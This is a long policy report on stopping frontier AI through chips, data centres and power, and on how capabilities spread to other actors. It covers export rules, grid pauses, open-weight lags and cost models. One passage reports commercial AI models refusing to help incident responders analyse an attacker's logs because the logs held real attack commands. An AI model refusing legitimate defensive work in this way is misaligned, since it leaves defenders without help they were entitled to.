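Any of the four types of group could hold a capable open-weight model with a few hundred thousand dollars and some technical skill. Among these groups, only universities, collectives and volunteer networks have built large models themselves, and even Marin's biggest training run was planned to use only about a two-hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4.

Most of these groups also rely on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw. Marin needs donors. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through storage from the internet company Cloudflare, and Pluralis decides which machines may join its runs. A criminal with a stolen account loses it when the victim or the provider notices. If a cloud company closes the account of a group that rents a server, the group can keep its copy of the weights but has to find other chips to run it. A group that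 buys its own server and downloads the weights is the most independent, because it then needs little more than electricity, cooling and occasional repairs.

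## Who can stop a frontier AI system through its chips, buildings or power?

Several parties can shut down a particular data centre, some within minutes. Stopping an AI system is harder, because anyone with a copy of the weights can restart it wherever there are enough chips. So far, governments have used their powers over chips, permits and grid connections mainly to limit what companies can build next.

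### The case for controlling hardware

The best-known argument for regulating AI through its hardware comes from Sastry and colleagues in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An AI model also depends on data and algorithms, but those are easy to copy and hard to trace. Computing power differs from them in five ways:

- Frontier developers need it in very large amounts.
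- Large sites are hard to hide.
- Regulators can count chips and add up their speed.
- A supplier can withhold chips, because they are physical goods.
- Very few companies make them.

Several steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on very few companies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the *high-bandwidth memory* that supplies the processors with data.

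The United States was already acting on similar reasoning. In October 2022 it barred sales of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations and restricted exports of the equipment for making them. An executive order in October 2023 required American developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a level no publicly known model had reached by early 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

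### How well the argument holds in 2026

Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, so the need for chips is a much weaker constraint once the weights exist.

The amount of hardware needed for training is also falling. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation required for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Marin's largest run is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a fortieth of 10²⁶. A project of that size could match one of today's 10²⁶-operation models in a little over three years at the slowest estimated rate, or in less than one year at the fastest. This range is too wide to predict how long a legal threshold based on computing power would stay useful.

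Large sites are still fairly easy to find if nobody hides them. Counting chips is less reliable, because counts miss smuggled chips (see the section on tracing chips).

Withholding chips from a company has not always kept the company from using them, as Chinese developers' reported renting of American chips abroad shows.

The chip supply chain remains very concentrated. Barnett expects tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold, because only a few factories make them. But Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of China's AI compute. Sastry and colleagues reported the worry that export controls would speed up China's efforts to supply itself, and the reply that China was working towards this long before 2022.

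Hardware controls are therefore most useful against an actor that wants to train a new frontier model but lacks a large supply of chips, and they do little against one that already has a model's weights and a server to run it on.

### Who could act, and how quickly

| Party | What it can do | Time before a running system feels it | Authority | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments that license chip exports | Refuse new chips, or restrict who may use chips abroad | Months or years | Export-control law | The United States, since 2022 |
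| Cloud companies | Disconnect a customer | Minutes | Contract, and export rules for some customers | No public case against a frontier developer |
| Landlords | Turn off shared power or cooling | Minutes, but rarely lawful while the tenant keeps to the lease | Lease | No public case against a frontier developer |
| Utilities and grid operators | Cut the supply or refuse a connection | Minutes for a cut; a refusal affects only new capacity | State law and grid rules | Texas, for new connections |
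| Permitting authorities | Withhold building or environmental permits | Usually never, if the site already has its permits | State and local law | Several American states and towns |

### Chip exporters and the American rules

A chip maker can turn down a customer, but the governments that license exports hold the main power. ASML, for example, needs a Dutch licence to ship its EUV machines to China. The United States claims the widest reach, because its *foreign direct product rule* also covers certain chips made abroad with American technology.

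In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule. The present rules, from the Commerce Department's export-control agency (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They are an interim final rule, which applies at once but can change after public comment, open in this case until 19 January 2027.

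Before the rule, exporters already needed licences to send chips to about 40 countries, and to companies anywhere with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying companies based in the United States. Exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless every party has prior approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

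The larger change concerns rented computing. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. BIS measures that amount in *total processing performance*, or TPP:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

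For an H100, this is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The limit is 12 million:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) repeats TechCrunch's estimate of about 750 chips, which is close to this figure. That many chips would need about seven years to perform 10²⁶ operations at 30% of their peak speed. But they could complete a training run the size of Marin's in about two months, or run more than 40 copies of Kimi K2. The limit rules out unlicensed frontier training at a single site but allows a good deal of other useful work.

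BIS adds up the computing at data centres that are "linked", meaning they share resources or workloads. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses products for online shoppers. It will consider licence applications case by case, so Chinese companies may still get permission to rent more computing.

The rule can also apply to chips that are already abroad. The owner of a foreign data centre needs a licence to start renting them to restricted customers above the limit. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". This threatens their future supply, but BIS cannot switch off chips already running there. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements as contestable.

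The rule also requires the factories to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips, and it leaves fewer ways to rebut this when the designer lacks American approval. Because so few factories can make such chips, BIS can check a large part of the world's supply through a small number of companies.

When BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule, it also removed its specific control on exports of model weights, which it had never enforced. American rules now focus more on hardware.

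Even a complete stop to chip exports would take time to affect a developer, because its existing models would keep running. If the world's stock of AI compute triples each year, as Epoch AI assumes in one projection, a company that gets no new chips will lose two thirds of its share within a year.

### Cloud companies and customer checks

A cloud company can disconnect a customer faster than any government can build a case against that customer, because it controls the servers and accounts, and its contract will usually let it suspend service for serious breaches. But it has little reason to disconnect a frontier developer, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google all earn rent from developers they partly own. A developer that rents from several cloud companies would lose only part of its capacity if one of them withdrew.

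Governments can give cloud companies a stronger reason to act by making them responsible for knowing their customers. The 2023 executive order included a requirement of this kind for foreign customers who rented enough computing to train a very large model. The November 2026 rule does something similar through the exporter. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the checks:

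1. The data centre finds out who its customers are, including whether companies or people from restricted countries own or control them, directly or indirectly.
2. The exporter obtains records of those checks and keeps them.
3. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before it ships the chips.

These checks concern who the customer is, not what it runs, so a company that passes them could still use the chips for work a government would want to stop. The checks also depend on exporters being willing to lose a sale over poor paperwork, although the threat of penalties gives them a reason to be careful.

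### Landlords, utilities and grid operators

A landlord that runs a site's pumps and power equipment could physically stop the chips within minutes, but the lease normally forbids this while the tenant keeps to its terms. A default, a court order or a government order could change that.

A grid operator has clearer authority to cut off power, at least in an emergency. For example, Utility Dive reports that a 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires data centres and other large, non-critical users to accept cuts during *load shedding*, the deliberate outages that prevent a wider blackout. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* notes that this requirement applies only to users connected after 31 December 2025, so many existing data centres are exempt.

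These cuts would not necessarily stop the computing. An analysis of an earlier version of the bill, published by the Texas Legislature, describes an order that a customer could satisfy either by using less power or by switching to its own generators. The purpose is to relieve the grid, which happens even if the chips keep running on a site's own diesel or gas. These provisions also do not give the grid operator a reason to disconnect a site because of what its AI is doing.

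Texas regulators now want new data centres to cut their power use quickly when instructed. They have also asked legislators to clarify the regulators' authority to impose further reliability requirements, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers*.

### The pause in Texas

Texas has also tried to control data centres before they connect. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking a connection through ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) states that no project may move forward until the audit is complete. In response, ERCOT postponed its first group study of large power users the same day and stopped approving the start of service for data centres and cryptocurrency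 mines of 75 MW or more, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. A developer with a finished building could therefore be unable to draw power from the grid.

The queue held more than 1,800 projects requesting over 474 GW, compared with a record demand of a little over 90 GW for the whole Texas grid. About 90% of the projects were data centres. Many of the projects will probably never be built. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it put 204 projects with 66.4 GW in its top category and excluded 373 projects with 302.2 GW from the study. The pause therefore held up less construction than headlines about its size suggest.

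The order had two large gaps. As Jacobs points out in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, it did not apply to projects that supply their own power or to projects outside ERCOT's territory, such as those around El Paso. On 21 September Abbott partly closed the first gap by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres as well. A gas plant beside a data centre needs an air permit even if it never connects to the grid.

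The second pause was harder to enforce. Campaign groups noticed in October that some construction permits for data centres were still going through, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency suspended those permits, then shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper.

The permit pause ended on 16 November. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX soon received an air permit for a planned $24 billion data centre at Starbase, its company town. The grid pause was apparently still in force on 28 November. ERCOT was due to report its findings on 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners were to discuss them a week later.

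The pause had a clear effect on disclosure. Before August, the utility commission had asked 377 data-centre companies about their water and power use, and only 28 (7%) replied. The Office of the Texas Governor (2026) cited this low response as a reason for the audit. By early November, ERCOT had replies from 93% of the 465 projects it asked. The groups surveyed were not identical, but the increase suggests that companies answer much more readily when their connection depends on it. The audit also requires each project to disclose its ownership and "controlling interests", which outsiders often struggle to establish.

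### Pauses after the November elections

Abbott lost the 3 November election to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to stop new data centres until the state passes stricter laws. *Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (The National, 2026) reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Ohio also pledged pauses. The Associated Press story *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (ABC News, 2026) confirms the wider trend. According to Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security consultancy, 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger regulation and 12 supported a ban or moratorium.

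In *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, Cleanview, which sells data on such projects, found nine states whose current or incoming governor had promised or already imposed a pause. These states have 158.6 GW of planned data centres, including 88.4 GW in Texas, 21.9 GW in Ohio and 20.2 GW in Georgia. All of OpenAI's planned sites are in states where the new governor backed a pause.

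"Planned" is a broad category, as the Texas queue shows. The 56.7 GW already under construction across the country is less exposed to the pledges, because most of them concern new building. Hinojosa said after the election that she did not think she could stop approved projects, according to Energy News Beat in *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*.

Governors usually appoint the regulators who oversee grid connections, and they influence permits and tax breaks, but lasting rules generally have to come from the legislature. In Texas, Republicans still hold the state Senate by 19 seats to 12. In Ohio they control both chambers, and the incoming governor, Amy Acton, has not said whether she would act by executive order. Her proposed moratorium would apply until projects use union labour, pay all their utility costs and supply their own energy. SB Energy's Pike County campus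 might meet some of these conditions, since its plans include a large power plant and the company has promised to pay for new transmission lines.

New York had already begun a year-long moratorium in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. Jacobs describes the moratorium as broader than the Texas order.

Towns and counties can also restrict data centres. Voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in November, and the side that wanted limits won at least 36, by Cleanview's count. In Piqua, Ohio, about 67% backed an amendment aimed at a 1.4 GW Meta campus. Among projects of known size, the measures directly affected less than 2 GW, but local officials elsewhere may now be more cautious.

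On-site power weakens the grid operator's position, because refusing a site a grid connection has no effect once the site's own plant is running. It also makes environmental permits more important. About 56 GW of the planned capacity in the nine states includes on-site gas generation, 45 GW of it in Texas, and a governor who controls the permitting agency could delay many of these plants.

### The drone strikes of March 2026

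A hostile government can disable a data centre by force, even without legal or contractual control over it. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Iran was responding to Epic Fury, an American military operation. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain site for supporting American military and intelligence work.

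Amazon confirmed that the attacks damaged the structures, interrupted the power supply and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water caused further damage inside. Brookings notes that the loss of cooling equipment, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline, so an attacker doesn't have to hit the chips.

The strikes are good evidence that data centres are fragile, but weaker evidence that attacking them can stop a frontier model. Brookings describes the targets as cloud facilities, which may serve many customers, and does not report that any developer lost a model. A developer with copies of its weights in other regions could restart its service there if it had enough spare chips.

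### What survives a shutdown

How much a developer loses when a site shuts down depends on what the site was doing. The work of running models for customers can move to other sites in small pieces, while a large training run may have to wait for a new cluster even if its checkpoint is safe. The shortage of computing in 2026 makes both moves harder. Even Google was renting chips from SpaceX, so a developer that lost a gigawatt of computing capacity would struggle to replace it quickly.

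The weights are a more lasting problem for anyone trying to stop a dangerous model. Barnett argues that even a government that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to others.

For this reason Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that governments act before such a model exists. They would prohibit training above a set amount of computation, gather larger clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and restrict research that makes the threshold less effective. Rival governments would verify one another's compliance. As a last resort, they could disconnect their chips and let foreign inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. That would be easy to check but would end all the useful work the chips were doing.

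No country has adopted a plan like this. The Texas audit suggests it would need a lot of groundwork, since Texas had difficulty getting basic facts even from companies within its own borders. An international agreement would also have to cover military sites, and Barnett acknowledges that some countries may refuse to open theirs.

### Building abroad

Pauses at home may push developers to build in other countries. Brookings lists faster access to power, lighter permitting rules and, in the Gulf, large amounts of state money among the attractions. Building data centres near foreign customers can also shorten response times. Around the time of the American elections, Google announced plans to invest $15 billion in Malaysia. Malaysia is one of the five countries newly subject to chip licences, but Google may not need one because of the exception for companies based in the United States.

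The host government gains power over whatever the developer builds. In a crisis, it could cut the electricity at once, whereas an American refusal to supply new chips would take much longer to have an effect.

A host country's bargaining position depends on how much capacity the developer has elsewhere. OpenAI was using 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Adding the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would have put about a third of its capacity in one foreign country. If OpenAI's American sites grow as planned, that share will be much smaller and the host's position weaker.

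Brookings suggests deciding which kinds of work can go to which countries. Answering customers' requests is easier to place abroad than training, since other sites can take over the load. It still carries a risk of theft, because each site must hold a full copy of the model's weights. A large training run would be harder to restart elsewhere, and interrupting it would delay the next model. A company's choice between a two-year wait in Texas and an earlier start in the Gulf may also depend on how exposed the site is to attack. No agreement with a host government can guarantee a site's physical safety, and protection against drones is expensive and unreliable.

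### The objection that such controls concentrate power

Anyone who can withhold computing to prevent a disaster can also abuse that power. Sastry and colleagues report objections that requiring licences for large amounts of computing could keep out new competitors, centralise power and let the largest companies shape the rules in their own favour. Export controls can also strengthen the countries and companies that already have chips, while curbing beneficial uses elsewhere.

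This concern is serious because a few American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and several of them compete with the developers that rent it. If governments rely on cloud companies to check customers, they give those companies more information about their rivals and another reason to refuse them service. A foreign developer would also have to trust the US government, which can change its rules at short notice. BIS released its November rule only three days before it took effect.

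High thresholds reduce the problem by exempting universities and small companies. But if algorithms keep improving, a government will have to lower its threshold to control the same level of ability, and the rules will then cover more of those users. Published criteria, a right of appeal and checks by someone other than a competitor would make abuse harder at any threshold. They would also slow decisions, which matters if the purpose is to stop a dangerous system quickly.

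## How do frontier capabilities reach other actors, and how quickly?

An actor that cannot train a frontier model today can wait until training gets cheaper, learn from frontier developers' publications or former staff, or obtain a model someone else has trained. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best *closed* models, whose developers keep the weights private.

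### The routes

| Route | What the recipient gains | Can the source withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rediscovery | The ability to build a similar model | No |
| Published research and staff moves | Methods and practical knowledge, but no weights or chips | No, though a developer can publish less in future |
| Open release of weights | A full copy to run, study and change | No |
| Distillation | Some of another model's abilities, in a model of its own | Only future access; the new model keeps what it has learned |
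| Theft of weights | A full copy, but no later versions | Not in practice, since the thief can make more copies |
| Paid access | The model's answers | Yes, by closing the account |

Independent rediscovery is usually the slowest route, but the second developer has an easier job than the first because it knows the goal is achievable. Published research can save more time, as with Covenant-72B, which used a variant of Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method. Staff who change employers also bring knowledge that rarely appears in papers, such as which approaches failed.

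Open release gives the recipient the most independence. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that its staff downloaded the weights and ran them on their own cloud servers. They didn't need an account with Z.ai, and Z.ai could not have cut off their access.

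The delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights varies. Commey estimates it at 264 days for the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and eleven days for Moonshot's Kimi K3, while DeepSeek released R1's weights on the day it announced the model. Even with the weights, a recipient may lack the hardware to run the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, well above the minimum needed to hold it in memory.

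Distillation can save a follower a lot of research, so the follower's own spending is a poor guide to what the capability cost to develop. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recalls the alarm in Washington when DeepSeek reported a training cost of roughly $6 million for R1, and argues that the picture has since become more complicated. CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distil. But distillation may not transfer every capability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness on the hardest cyber tasks. Other possible reasons are that Moonshot had less computing power or trained the model less on such work.

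Paid access is the only route that the developer can fully close, as Anthropic temporarily did for foreign users of its most advanced models in 2026. Even then, a customer may already have distilled the model and published the result.

Closing one route may therefore help little while others stay open. Commey assumes that each route has a constant chance of succeeding at any moment, independently of the others. If theft and distillation would each take two years on average, an actor that tries both would succeed after one year on average. Blocking theft completely would delay that actor by only one year on average.

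### How researchers measure a lag

The usual method starts with the follower's score on a test and looks for the date when a leading developer first reached it:

lag = release date of the follower's model − date when a leader's model first scored at least as high

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this formula to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Despite that short lag, the best closed model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The difference in ability can therefore be large even when the lag is short, if the leaders are improving quickly.

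Open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That equals 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's own combined index, and is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag has widened slightly since the previous measurement in October 2025, when it averaged three months, or about 7 points, but a single strong release could reverse a change this small.

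The average also depends on how analysts treat a sudden jump in scores. Suppose closed models reach a score of 40 in January and 50 in July, and the first open model to pass 40 comes out in November and scores 50. By the formula above, that model is four months behind, but open models took ten months to reach 40. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also counts these longer gaps so that recent and older data are comparable. For this reason, one data point for the open model Kimi K2.5 shows a gap of ten months, although the model was closer to the frontier than that.

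The gap between Chinese and American models differs from the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That average covers a longer period than the four-month figure and includes models regardless of whether their weights are public.

### Lags on cyber tasks

General scores may hide differences in the abilities that worry governments most. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on cyber tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the two open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. In internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the institute had found a gap of six to ten months.

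The new estimate is based on two kinds of test. The first had 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second set of tests used simulated computer networks. The main example, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was new, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was longer than the headline range. UK AISI gives the network tests less weight because there are fewer of them and they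 lack active defenders.

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, narrowed the gap but did not close it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on about 20.

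Later results also suggest a lag of more than four months on some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on a cyber index, and that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

### Why the real gap may be larger

Developers can train their models to do well on public benchmarks, sometimes using the test questions themselves. Some tests are also too easy to separate strong models. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 illustrate both problems. On GPQA, a public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 90.9%. But on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 60.7%. GLM-5.2 was also well behind the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test, although the two were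 about equal on cyber tasks.

The problem extends beyond one model. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that factor to Epoch AI's four-month estimate would give a lag of nearly eight months, though Epoch AI's index may not have the same bias. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suggests that open-weight models can do well on tests but cope less well with unfamiliar problems. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, but CAISI's private tests give his view some independent support.

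Other errors make open models look worse than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up to them. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, objects that CAISI and Epoch AI use simple test programs rather than the coding tools that developers train their models to use. It also argues that CAISI's choice of benchmarks can exaggerate the gap. Even so, the gap it reports from Epoch AI's index since R1 is three to seven months, close to the four to eight months that UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives based on outside data.

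Benchmarks cannot account for models that are unavailable to testers. According to Commey, OpenAI's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face identified the main cause as IM1, a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Such models put a leader further ahead than its public releases suggest. If a leader used a model privately for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight developer released its own immediately, a measured lag of four months would mean an actual lag of seven. The follower may also have unreleased models, which would narrow the gap.

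Published estimates of the lag describe how quickly the best available open models catch up with the best available closed ones. They are a poor guide to what a particular intelligence agency or criminal group can do, because one that steals the weights of the leading developer's newest model, for example, has no lag.

### What happens as reproduction gets cheaper

A capability continues to spread after the first follower has matched it, because more actors can afford it each year. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the think tank RAND, builds a theoretical model of this process:

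1. Better hardware, more efficient algorithms and wider knowledge lower the cost of reproducing a capability.
2. Each actor compares that cost with what the capability is worth to it. As the cost falls, more actors want to acquire it.
3. The authorities will tolerate only some of these actors, so the number they have to stop grows.
4. If enforcement then costs more than governments can sustain, the controls fail even though nobody has relaxed them.

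The cost of reproduction can fall surprisingly fast. If it starts at *C*₀ and falls by a factor of *f* each year, it reaches *C* after:

years = ln(*C*₀ ÷ *C*) ÷ ln(*f*)

The table applies this to a capability that initially costs $1 billion. The rates are assumptions for illustration, not Sytsma's estimates. Threefold and sixtyfold are the low and high ends of Barnett's range for how much better algorithms reduce the computation needed. Total cost may fall more slowly than computation because developers also pay for staff and data, but cheaper chips would make it fall faster.

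| Assumed yearly fall in cost | Time until it costs $10 million | Delay if a control doubles the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 7.6 months |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 4.6 months |
| Sixtyfold | 1.1 years | 2.0 months |

The last column shows why Sytsma expects export controls and rules on cloud access to delay a capability's spread rather than stop it permanently. These measures most affect actors for whom the capability is barely worth the price. A rich government that values it at many times its cost will buy or build it anyway.

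Sytsma concludes that controls fail only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. Judging by the steps of the model, the conditions are that costs keep falling, that many unwelcome actors want the capability at the lower price, and that enforcement gets too expensive as their number grows. If algorithmic progress stalled, or if governments could monitor a thousand actors for little more than the cost of monitoring ten, the controls could last much longer. Sytsma therefore recommends investing in enforcement whose cost rises slowly with the number of actors.

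The gradual decline in the table is too optimistic if someone publishes or steals the weights, because the cost of acquiring the capability then drops at once from the price of training a model to the much lower price of running one. Sytsma's longer-term advice to use the time gained to protect whatever else an attacker needs also applies here. For a biological weapon, that might mean controlling materials and laboratory equipment, which remain scarce even when a capable model is easy to obtain.

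### A follower that learns from the leader

Costs can fall for everyone at once, but a follower also gains directly from the leader's work. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a follower that makes progress in two ways:

progress per month = own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion. It closes a fixed fraction, *δ*, of the remaining gap each month, so the further behind a follower is, the more it learns from the leader. With *δ* at 10.6% a month, as in Gan's main example, diffusion alone would still leave 28% of the gap after a year, and the follower would need its own research to close the rest.

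A leader that stops therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead in months suggests. If the follower's own research adds a constant amount *a* each month and the gap is *G* when the leader stops, the follower catches up after:

months = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*, where *u* = *δ* × *G* ÷ *a*

Here *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. In Gan's main example, which also allows for growing computing power, the follower starts six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, and needs twelve months to catch up.

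These numbers are much less certain than they look. Gan takes the six-month lead and the twelve-month catch-up time from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Gan then chose *δ* and the speed of the follower's own research to fit them, so the twelve months are an input to the model rather than a prediction. In a simpler version of the calculation with the same catch-up time, diffusion provides 94% of the follower's progress if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight months.

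The leader's extra time shrinks if the follower relies less on diffusion. A follower that is six months behind and keeps pace entirely through its own research catches up in 6.0 months, or in 4.4 if it has as much computing power as the leader. If both sides pause but keep adding chips, a follower that secretly restarts after two years also catches up faster, in 5.7 months instead of twelve.

In Gan's model, a leader can also slow down without losing its position, as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the main example, the follower's research would run at about 13% of the leader's full speed if both were at the same level. Slowing down is not necessarily safer, since it can leave the world exposed to a dangerous follower for longer.

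Gan also tests what would slow the follower down. Halving the rate of diffusion, as better protection of research secrets might do, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, a rough stand-in for chip controls, lengthens it to 13.5 months. The longer delay from halving diffusion doesn't show that secrecy works better, because that cut is twice as large. For equal small cuts, the two have about the same effect when the catch-up time is twice the lead.

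A fixed fraction fits published research and staff moves better than it fits theft or open release, which can close most of the gap in a day. It also assumes that *δ* stays the same when the leader changes its behaviour, but a leader that stopped publishing and restricted access to its models would probably lower *δ*.

### Whom does withholding delay?

A developer that withholds a model hopes to delay attackers and give defenders time to prepare. Commey argues that attackers may get a similar capability sooner than defenders, because intelligence agencies and organised criminals have other routes to it, while a small software project that wants to fix its security flaws usually has none.

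The argument compares two waiting times. Let λ be the rate at which a group finds an adequate substitute for the withheld model, so that its average wait is 1 ÷ λ years. The probability that it has one after *t* years is:

1 − e^(−λ*t*)

In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute for an unpublished model, and defenders take about 1.43 years. After one year, the adversaries have a 61% chance of having a substitute and the defenders have a 50% chance. Publishing the model would raise both to 100%, so the defenders would gain more. This holds whenever the adversaries find substitutes faster and the model is equally useful to both groups.

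Restrictions on AI models can hinder defenders, as they did after the Hugging Face attack. The company's staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models they tried first refused because the material contained real attack commands, so the team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. The refusals came from safeguards on models already on sale, so this is not quite a case of a developer withholding a model, but it shows the value of having a copy that nobody else controls.

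Commey's conclusion depends on several conditions that may not hold:

- **Defenders may find substitutes faster.** If adversaries need five years on average and defenders eight months, publishing the model adds 3.7 times as much capability for the adversaries after one year.
- **The model may be more useful for attack.** In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast but get five times as much use from the model. Publication then helps them slightly more than it helps the defenders.
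- **Publication also reaches people with no other route.** An amateur who could never steal or distil a model gets nearly its full benefit from a public release. Safeguards that an expert can remove may still stop some of these people.
- **The harm may be permanent.** A developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot take back a published one.

One compromise is to give selected defenders the model before publishing it. This works only if they install their protections before adversaries find a substitute. With Commey's baseline rates, a defender succeeds within a one-year head start about 70% of the time. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, the chance falls to 11%, and even an unlimited head start would barely improve it.

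Commey also compared policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31%, permanent restriction in 18% and publishing with minimal safeguards in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they change considerably with the range of assumptions. With a wider range, permanent restriction was best in 32% of combinations, almost level with safeguarded publication at 33%.

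The dispute depends on waiting times that nobody has measured. UK AISI's figure of four to seven months cannot replace them, because it covers only the arrival of a comparable open model, which may come long before a small organisation can use it and long after a spy has stolen the original. A developer that withholds a model to help defenders could at least record how many defenders have received it and how soon they fixed the flaws it found.

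## Can an unannounced AI data centre be found?

Researchers outside government have located dozens of large AI data centres and estimated their size from satellite images and public records. Most of these sites had already appeared in news reports, permits or company statements. A site that appears in none of these is much harder to find, and below about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, the building starts to look like many others.

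The owner of an unannounced data centre may still file the usual permits. The site is harder to find if the owner is trying to conceal it.

### How Epoch AI finds and measures a site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers build their database:

1. They collect leads from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media.
2. They find the site in satellite images and follow its construction over time.
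3. They look for permits and company documents that give the number of buildings, the equipment and the owner.
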